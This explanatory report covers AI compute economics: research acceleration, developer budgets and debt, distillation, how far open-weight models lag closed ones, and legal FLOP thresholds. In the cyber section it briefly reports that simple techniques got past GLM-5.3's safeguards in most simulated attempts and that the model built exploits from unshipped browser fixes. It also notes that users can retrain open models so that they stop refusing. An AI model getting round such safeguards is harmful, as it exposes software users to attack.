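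Tadepalli applies the formula to METR's finding. If agents make researchers K times as productive, the researchers have K times as many ideas ready to test, so Anthropic has a strong reason to give them K times the research compute. If it does, progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K times, as fast, and AI accounts for only 55% of the speedup. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI. METR had ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but training compute is separate from research compute.

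The argument assumes that Anthropic could add chips easily. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year, but much of that spending goes to serving customers, and chip rents rose in 2026. If research compute grew more slowly than Tadepalli supposes, AI's share of the acceleration is higher. Both numbers could also be right, in a sense. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because its agents had made it useful, the agents caused the acceleration, but the compute was still necessary for it. The need for compute is the more useful fact for a regulator, and Tadepalli takes it as a reason to restrict research compute as well as training runs.

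The division of credit also matters to Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that the cause is plausibly AI and not more compute or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The case would be weaker on Tadepalli's figures, because more than half of the acceleration would have come from something other than AI.

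Over the longer term, the answer depends on the returns to research. Suppose doubling cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, automated researchers could keep speeding up their own progress on a fixed stock of chips. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Ho argues that assuming progress of only threefold a year makes these estimates too low, while counting gains from larger training runs as research gains makes them too high. In February 2026 he thought the compute bottleneck would probably be strong, but gave about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in a single year. METR's later assessment is some evidence for faster progress, though the disputed 80% is the part most relevant to his question.

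### How much of the progress did money buy?

Treating algorithmic progress as free distorts the three-way split. Leaving research compute out of the cost figures does not by itself do so, because the split depends only on growth rates. If research spending is always ten times the cost of final runs, both grow at the same rate.

Greenblatt's formula can be used to correct for this. Doubling both research compute and labour doubles progress in the formula, so 45% of the gains from better algorithms and data can be attributed to research compute and 55% to labour. If bigger budgets account for 78% of the growth in research compute, as they do for training compute, about 35% of the share attributed to algorithms and data should be attributed to budgets instead. The last column also counts all research labour as spending, whether on salaries or AI agents.

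| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Budget share in the three-way split | With research compute | With research compute and labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 60% | 68% | 81% |
| 3× | 46% | 60% | 83% |
| 10× | 32% | 53% | 85% |

The simple split understates the role of money most when algorithms seem to matter most. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, budgets fall to a third of the total in the three-way split, but counting research compute is enough to bring their share back above half. Correcting for ideas that help more at larger scale also raises the budget share, from 53% to about 69% in the LSTM comparison, and adding research compute takes it to about 73%.

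These percentages are illustrative. Greenblatt chose the exponents as a plausible model of research at a frontier company, and nobody has measured them across the whole industry. The last column is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that frontier developers paid for every idea. Barnett classes seven of his 36 innovations as academic, and the developers probably did not pay for most of those.

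A developer can also benefit from algorithmic research that another developer paid for. OpenAI spent billions of dollars on failed experiments, but a rival that learns from a paper or a released model which approach worked can skip most of them. The rival gets the algorithmic gain close to free, so the simple split between cheaper compute, better algorithms and bigger budgets describes its position better than that of frontier developers.

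## Can budgets keep growing, and what changes if they stop?

Frontier developers can probably keep raising their budgets at roughly the recent rate until about 2028. After that, spending that kept growing at the same rate would soon take up a large part of the world economy. If budgets stopped growing, the frontier would advance about half as fast as it does now, while the cost of matching existing models would keep falling.

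### What whole companies spend

A developer's compute budget covers experiments and customers' use of its models as well as final training runs. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, reports for Epoch AI that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. What Anthropic spent in that quarter would have paid for about 20 final runs like Grok 4's.

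OpenAI started with a bigger budget than Anthropic. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter spending rate was almost $40 billion a year, so the gap has narrowed.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes on future models. In the first half of 2026, the company spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development, about four times the $2.4 billion it cost to serve customers. These figures come from its stock market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). A company short of money could cut the research without turning customers away, though some might later leave for a rival with better models.

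### Two companies and the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same capacity. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably at least 1 million, out of roughly 16 million in operation worldwide. Anthropic has since agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second for up to $15 billion a year. Renting Colossus 1 gives Anthropic about 300,000 H100-equivalents without adding to the world's total.

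The two companies' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's for long. Suppose they have a fifth of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and reaches 80% within five years. The total may also grow more slowly. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock settled at that rate, the two companies would need all of it in less than three and a half years. Google, Meta and many others want chips too, so the two companies' growth would have to fall towards the world's rate well before then.

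Growth in the world's new computing capacity depends on how much the industry spends and how quickly chips improve. The largest cloud companies have raised their capital spending by about 70% a year, and a dollar has bought about 49% more chip performance each year. Together, these imply that new capacity grows 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5-fold a year, which matches the sales figures. Fourfold annual growth would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, AI investment would then reach about $19 trillion in 2030, around a sixth of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

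### Where the money comes from

Revenue has so far grown fast enough to support the spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Coding agents may have brought in a temporary surge of customers when they became good enough in late 2025. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, but only threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open a new market, so that growth continues for as long as the models improve. The paper points out that if revenue tripled every year, frontier AI would reach the size of the world economy in about six years, so either growth slows or the economy changes enormously.

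Revenue growth shows signs of slowing, but from a very fast pace. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, twelve times that of a year earlier. Revenue grew about 45% from the previous quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls disappointing by the company's standards. Four such quarters would still raise revenue 4.4-fold, enough to keep pace with compute spending.

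Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the quarter was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. Anthropic has to revalue such notes when its share price rises, as Mowshowitz explains for an earlier loss. Rubio-Licht attributes the loss largely to compute, but the company spent much less on compute than it earned in revenue.

Anthropic's commitments are a better reason for concern. The company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, and about $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, or one and a half times its current annual revenue. Kahn notes that many customers pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not anyone uses the chips.

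If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would use up its $448 billion in commitments during 2028. Anthropic has promised enough to be in serious trouble if its revenue stalls, but it has not yet committed to spending enough for four more years of growth at the recent rate.

Anthropic also has large cash reserves, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion. That would cover more than three years of compute at the current rate with no revenue, or about 15 months if spending continued to quadruple. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, the company proposed to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

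Developers do not have to pay for hardware up front either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. In the largest deal, lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company that exists only to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders.

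If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom, which ships the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the hardware. It then covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75% interest. The other $4.5 billion has no guarantee and is repaid last, so it pays 8.5%.

Five data centres account for another $15.2 billion, and Google guarantees part of the rent. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The $4.5 billion lent without a guarantee supports this, because those lenders accepted the risk that Anthropic would default. However, all the loans were made during a boom, so they are weak evidence of how lenders would behave after a large default.

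The guarantees also tie the suppliers' finances to those of their customers. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is more likely to spread. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026 and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors expected less revenue from AI.

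Cloud companies used to pay for most of their building from their own income, but their spending is catching up with that income. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that their capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected this spending to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Further growth therefore depends more on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds faster than companies can revise their building plans.

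### Chips, power and time to build

A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A developer that quadruples its compute every year must therefore plan sites now for 16 times its current compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the risk of buying too much capacity, which cuts into margins, or too little, which loses customers.

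OpenAI's capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecasts for 2027 were in the low double digits. To reach 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year, slower than before, and the sites would cost their owners roughly $380 billion. Money alone can't secure the sites, because each also needs a large grid connection and permits. Anthropic's programme used several developers partly so that they could build in different places at the same time.

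Chip production can expand quickly once factories are ready. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. But demand still exceeded supply in November, and memory remained a bottleneck.

The size of data centres may also limit how large a single training run can be. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak 16-bit speed, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what the fivefold trend implies for the largest run at the end of 2026. By January 2028 the trend would reach about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Meta's planned Hyperion site, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, would need more than seven months for a run of that size, which is close to the nine-month point where runs stop making economic sense. To stay on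 the trend after that, developers would need even larger sites or would have to train one model across several.

Budgets seem more likely to keep growing until about 2028 than to stop earlier, because the companies have already arranged much of the money and begun work on many of the sites. A fall in revenue could still interrupt this growth, since Anthropic's lenders are counting on future sales. But a slowdown seems likely from 2028 or 2029 even if nothing goes wrong, because OpenAI and Anthropic will have less of other companies' compute left to take over.

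### What flat budgets would do

If frontier developers kept spending the same amount on each new training run, training compute would grow only as fast as compute per dollar, or about 1.43-fold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithmic efficiency still tripled each year, effective compute would grow about 4.3-fold a year (1.43 × 3) instead of 15-fold. Progress that now takes a year would take ln 15 / ln 4.3 years, or about 22 months.

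| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Effective compute with budgets growing 3.5× | Effective compute with flat budgets | Time for what is now a year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 8× | 2.3× | 30 months |
| 3× | 15× | 4.3× | 22 months |
| 10× | 50× | 14× | 18 months |

The slowdown would not be immediate. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was new. The same spending a year later, with each dollar buying 1.49 times as much compute, would nearly double the stock. A developer with a flat total budget could also move compute from experiments to its final runs. Final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so this could keep run sizes on trend for just under two years, but by then the company would have no compute left for experiments.

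Efficiency gains would probably slow too, partly because some of them come from scale. In the small experiments that compared Transformers with the older LSTM design, the Transformer's advantage grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.39. At that rate, a fivefold increase in compute raises the advantage 1.9-fold, while a 1.43-fold increase raises it only 1.15-fold.

Research would also have fewer resources. Tadepalli notes that neither researchers nor chips achieve much without the other. Greenblatt's formula, which combines the two, allows a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that algorithmic efficiency depends on all the research effort so far, that spending on researchers and on research compute each grew 3.5-fold a year, and that efficiency tripled each year. If both budgets then stay flat, efficiency improves 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and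 1.4-fold in the third. Effective compute grows 2.9-fold, 2.2-fold and 1.9-fold in those years, well below the 4.3-fold in the table.

This is only an illustration, and AI agents are the main reason it could be wrong. If each new model does more research on the same chips, research labour keeps growing even when budgets do not. The 4.3-fold figure therefore depends on agents making up for most of the lost spending.

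### Who gains when the frontier slows

If budgets stopped growing, small developers would gain less than one might expect. A leader with ten times a follower's budget has ten times its effective compute whether or not budgets are growing. The follower reaches the leader's present level in about ten months when effective compute grows 15-fold a year, but would take 19 months if flat budgets slowed that growth to 4.3-fold. A developer whose budget could never keep up with the leaders' would at least stop falling further behind, and one that could still raise its budget 3.5-fold a year would close a tenfold gap in less than two years.

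Who could do that depends on why the leaders stopped. If lenders withdrew, Google and Meta would have an advantage, because they own most of their chips and have large profits from other businesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A default would also move hardware to other companies. Broadcom could find another customer for Anthropic's TPUs or have them sold, and many such sales would make compute cheaper for smaller developers.

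Developers might also slow down by choice. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic expects its figures on compute use to shift if companies coordinate the pace of frontier development, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The chips and money would still exist in a coordinated slowdown, so companies outside the agreement would gain the most.

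If budgets stopped growing, training FLOP would give regulators a worse guide to capability. Assuming threefold efficiency gains, training compute now accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a log scale, but it would account for only 25% with flat budgets. Rules that count a company's research compute would lose less of their usefulness, since more of the remaining progress would come from experiments. They would also keep covering the same large companies as long as those companies maintained their research budgets.

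A slower frontier would also change how much warning governments get. While budgets grow 3.5-fold a year, each new capability costs more when it first appears, so it takes longer to come within a small developer's reach. If the cost of a given capability falls 4.3-fold a year, each year of budget growth lengthens that delay by about ten months. With flat budgets, the delay would stay constant, at a little over three years if the cost has to fall a hundredfold. Governments would face fewer new dangers each year, but their time to prepare for each one would stop increasing.

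## Do falling costs let smaller developers catch up?

Falling costs eventually let smaller developers reach any given capability, but relying on them alone takes years, and the leaders advance in the meantime. Yet the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by only about three to seven months. Their developers could catch up sooner by copying the leaders' methods, training on the outputs of stronger models or spending heavily themselves. Everyone else could then download the models without paying to train them.

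### One improvement, two effects

Pilz and colleagues modelled this process with a quantity they call compute investment efficiency, which is how much performance a developer gets for the money it spends on training compute. They break it into two steps:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

A developer that invests i dollars gets a compute budget of b = f_h(i) FLOP, where f_h is hardware price-performance. That budget yields performance p = f_a(b), such as accuracy on a test, where f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Therefore p = f_a(f_h(i)), or f_c(i) for short. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same investment i yields higher performance f_c(i) each year.

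Cheaper training shifts the whole curve of performance against investment, so the access effect (the same performance for less money) and the performance effect (more performance for the same money) occur together. Unless something else in the model changes, cheaper training cannot help small developers without also helping large ones.

Performance here means what researchers can measure directly, while capabilities are the real-world problems a model can solve. A capability can appear abruptly even though performance rises smoothly. Suppose budgets stay constant and "Capability X" appears at a certain level of performance. The largest investors reach that level first, companies with moderate budgets follow as efficiency improves, and individuals and academic groups come last. By then, the largest investors have gone well beyond X.

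Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to reach dangerous capabilities first too, but this only follows if those capabilities require high general performance. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, around a thousandth of GPT-3's compute, and similar tools could help somebody design a biological weapon. A small developer could discover that kind of danger first. Large developers can also miss what their own models can do until the public, including malicious users, has access to the models.

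### Where leaders lose their advantage

Whether the leader's margin lasts depends on the shape of the curve, which the model leaves open. One simple choice is:

score = E / (1 + E)

E is effective compute, measured in units of the amount that gives a score of 50%. Suppose the leader always has 100 times the follower's effective compute. At first the follower's E is 0.01, so it scores 1% and the leader scores 50%. If both become ten times as efficient, the scores are 9% and 91%, so the gap widens. After another tenfold gain, the scores are 50% and 99%. After a further hundredfold gain, the follower scores 99% and the leader is less than one point ahead, though it still has 100 times the effective compute.

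A ceiling like this can be technical, when the model has already learned everything it can about the task from its training data. It can also be practical. For example, a voice-controlled app that recognises a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rare words, so its developer has no reason to pay for a frontier model.

Leading developers can keep their market after losing their technical edge. Their models may be built into products that customers find hard to leave, or their costs may be lower than a small rival can match. In trading and lawsuits, where one side wins at the other's expense, even a slightly better model can be worth a lot.

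Pilz and colleagues also relax their starting assumptions. Large investors have in fact raised their budgets faster than others, and they keep some of their algorithms secret and design their own chips, all of which widens their lead. But smaller developers can use models they did not train, through a paid service or by downloading the parameters, and thieves can steal models.

### How long a $200 million run stays expensive

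Suppose a frontier developer spends $200 million on a training run and a smaller one can afford $1 million. The cost of matching the model must fall 200-fold. If FLOP per dollar grows by a factor h each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, the wait is:

years = ln 200 / (ln h + ln a)

The table uses the 49% yearly improvement that chip buyers saw from 2023 to 2025, and then no improvement at all.

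| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Wait if compute gets 1.49× cheaper each year | Wait if compute gets no cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 years | No end |
| 1.6× | 6 years | 11 years |
| 3× | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 10× | 2 years | 2.3 years |

The right-hand column better fits a developer that rented its chips in 2026, when rents rose. Losing the hardware gain nearly doubles the wait if algorithms improve slowly, but adds only about four months if they improve tenfold a year. The choice of hardware trend likewise matters mainly when algorithms improve slowly. At the older estimate of 30% a year, the wait would be 20 years with hardware gains alone, while the bottom row would hardly change.

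Two older cases suggest which rows are realistic. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 200-fold fall in four years. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in rented compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that pace, a 200-fold fall takes about four and a half years. Both cases combine hardware and algorithms, and both are near the threefold row. Recent estimates of how fast latecomers can cut their compute are mostly higher, so two to five years is a reasonable range for a wait that began in 2026.

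The smaller developer needs more than $1 million, however, because that covers only the final run. Final runs took about 12% of Z.ai's research compute budget, and at that ratio the whole project would cost around $8 million before salaries.

The leaders also keep advancing while costs fall. If frontier budgets kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the leaders would be spending about $17 billion on a single run by the time the old model cost $1 million to match, three and a half years later. Budgets may not grow that long, but a developer that waits for costs to fall will only reach capabilities that the leaders have already surpassed.

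### Why copying costs less than leading

Tenfold gaps in compute are common. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Ho's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). The essay considers three ways for developers with little compute to catch up: inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, and learning from the leaders' models. A method can close the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

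Ho doubts that inventing better algorithms lets smaller developers catch up. A shortage of compute may push a small lab to try risky ideas for saving it, and DeepSeek has produced several good ones. But experiments need compute, the richest companies can outbid others for researchers, and some inventions bring larger gains in larger training runs.

Copying methods is faster than inventing them. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 within seven months, knowing only the outline of its design. Their system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80% to AlphaFold 2's 90% and used roughly half the compute. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several companies had reasoning models of their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative estimate for o1.

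Leaders also learn methods from smaller labs by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their staff. A follower that learned every secret of a new model on release day would still need perhaps three months to train its own. For these reasons, Ho does not think copied methods are worth a factor of ten.

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, is different because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In its original sense, the developer trains a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. These carry more information than the teacher's final choice because they also show which other answers were nearly right. A classic example is DistilBERT, which the company Hugging Face made in 2019 from Google's language model BERT. It had 40% fewer parameters than BERT and ran 60% faster,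 yet kept about 97% of BERT's performance on tests of language understanding.

Rivals of a closed model usually cannot see those probabilities, so they collect its written answers and train on them, which the industry also calls distillation. This takes little text compared with most training. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, to pass R1's reasoning skills to smaller models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its millions of exchanges with Claude. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $100,000 and 100 billion would cost $2.5 million. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. A rival still has to pay for its own base model and experiments, but the closed model's developer has already paid to find out what a good answer looks like.

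DeepSeek's results with Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, show how much scores drop as the student model gets smaller. The tests are a mathematics competition (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
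| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student does nearly as well as its teacher on MATH, but scores almost a third lower on the science questions, which depend more on knowledge. MATH scores are already close to the maximum, so the test makes distillation look better than it is. A developer can also tune a student for the tests people will use to judge it.

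Ho finds only a little broader evidence. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the small model does clearly worse on some other tests. From this he guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. Distillation works less well for long, complicated tasks, which a model has to practise itself by trial and error. The leaders can also keep their strongest models from the public, so that others can't distil from them.

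### A lag of three to seven months

Open-weight models offer the best data on how far followers are behind, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI regularly compares them with closed models on its general capability index and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index and counts, for each major open-weight model, the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

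Separate studies cover hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute ran the tests for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on an Epoch AI index made up of cyber tests.

| What the tests measure | Date | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
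| General capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability (GLM-5.2) | July 2026 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| General capability (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Cyber skills (GLM-5.2) | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

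AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 matched closed models that were four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one that was almost seven months older. One of these simulations has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives the simulations less weight because there are few of them. In its tests, open-weight models from most of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, so the gap had narrowed.

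These figures can change by a month depending on when the lag is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. No better open-weight model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. At release, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. The choice of test can have a larger effect. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, in Z.ai's own results, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known security flaws.

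Most known biases make the lag look too short. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because the private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes serve degraded versions. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies take months to release a finished model, and that Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs. The lag between release dates is therefore shorter than the lag between the models the laboratories have internally.

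Falling costs appear to explain only part of the short lag. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten months behind if effective compute grew 15-fold a year for both, and seven months behind if it grew 50-fold. A four-month lag implies that the leader has only 2.5 to 3.7 times as much effective compute as the follower. Something else must make up the remaining factor of 3 or 4, and distillation, which Ho thinks is worth several-fold, is about the right size.

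That is suggestive at best. The tenfold gap compares the spending of whole companies, and the gap between their largest training runs may be smaller. Slow releases could also account for the difference. If the leaders hold a finished model for three months, an apparent four-month lag is really seven months, and the faster rate of progress explains all of it without distillation. Either way, the observed lag applies to followers with budgets in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer with $1 million still has to wait years.

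### Downloading a model instead of training one

When a developer releases a model openly, nobody else has to pay to train it. The $200 million calculation applies only to people who want to train their own model, and few people who want to use a capability need to do that.

Running a large model still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K2.6, with its 500 gigabytes of parameters, fits on a server with eight H100s, which costs about $22 an hour at October's transaction price. Smaller models need much less, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

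The price of running models is falling too. *The Price of Progress* multiplies the number of tokens a model needs to complete a test by the price of those tokens, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive to run if its answers are very long. From April 2024 to late 2025, the price of a given score on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The software engineering figure is much less certain than the others because its data covered only 19 models.

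Prices also fell at very different rates depending on capability. On the science questions, they fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. These figures follow the cheapest models at each level of performance, and prices across all models fell roughly half as fast. Hosting companies can compete to serve an open-weight model, so its price should track its costs more closely. Dividing the price trend for those models by the improvement in chips gives the study's threefold yearly gain from better algorithms.

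The data end before rents rose in 2026, so hardware has probably contributed less since then. They also describe capabilities that already exist. Last year's capability now costs a fraction of last year's price, but the cost of running the same tests on the newest models at each point stayed flat or rose, because better models are larger and write longer answers.

Open-weight models are often the cheaper way to get an existing capability. AISI calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the companies' advertised prices, and the cost on another host would differ.

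Developers also have more control over a paid service than over a model people can download. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to the copies on other people's machines. Users can also retrain a copy so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

How soon a capability becomes free to everyone therefore depends on the choices of a few companies. Epoch AI gives examples of how often they change policy. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models were the way forward, but the company later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek-R1 was released. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps its best ones closed. None of these decisions followed from the cost of training. A company can reverse its policy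 for its next model, but it can't take back one it has already published.

### Lasting concentration or steady diffusion

The argument for lasting concentration starts with compute. The leading developers have far more of it than anyone else, and Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. The leaders' models also increasingly help with the research for the next ones. Leaders who feel threatened by distillation can stop selling access to their best models. If this argument is right, smaller developers will always trail the leaders, and the strongest systems will stay with a few companies.

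The case for steady diffusion is that followers have stayed a few months behind the leaders since 2024, even though the leaders' budgets have multiplied. Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, since followers who learn from the leaders' models have less to learn from them as they get close.

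So far, the evidence fits a roughly constant lag better than a shrinking or growing one. Ho attributes this to the compute gap, which he thinks has not changed much either, though he expects it may widen in the next few years as American companies build very large data centres. Even if the lag stays constant in months, the gap in ability could grow, because a four-month lag would cover twice as much progress if the frontier began to move twice as fast.

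Cyber skills are the first serious test of the prediction that the largest spenders reach dangerous capabilities first and others follow. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts.

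They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the safeguards they compare are Anthropic's. The evidence that the capability has spread does not come only from them, since Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models. In August, according to Axios, Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. It later published the weights.

The five months gave defenders a head start, but a fix protects people only once it reaches their computers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

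## What happens to legal compute thresholds as costs fall?

A legal threshold set at a fixed number of FLOP gets worse each year at identifying the most capable models. Bigger budgets and cheaper chips bring more models over it, including many well behind the frontier, while better algorithms and data let developers build more capable models without reaching it. In December 2026, the main thresholds were 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in three American states. At October's compute rental prices, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $19 million and one of 10²⁶ about $190 million.

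### The lines in December 2026

The 10²⁶ FLOP threshold dates from October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report larger training runs to the federal government. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, most state bills still use 10²⁶ FLOP as their reference point, and the negotiators of the EU's AI Act used it as a benchmark.

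The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to know in advance, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities. The provider must assess and reduce the model's risks, secure it against attackers and report serious incidents.

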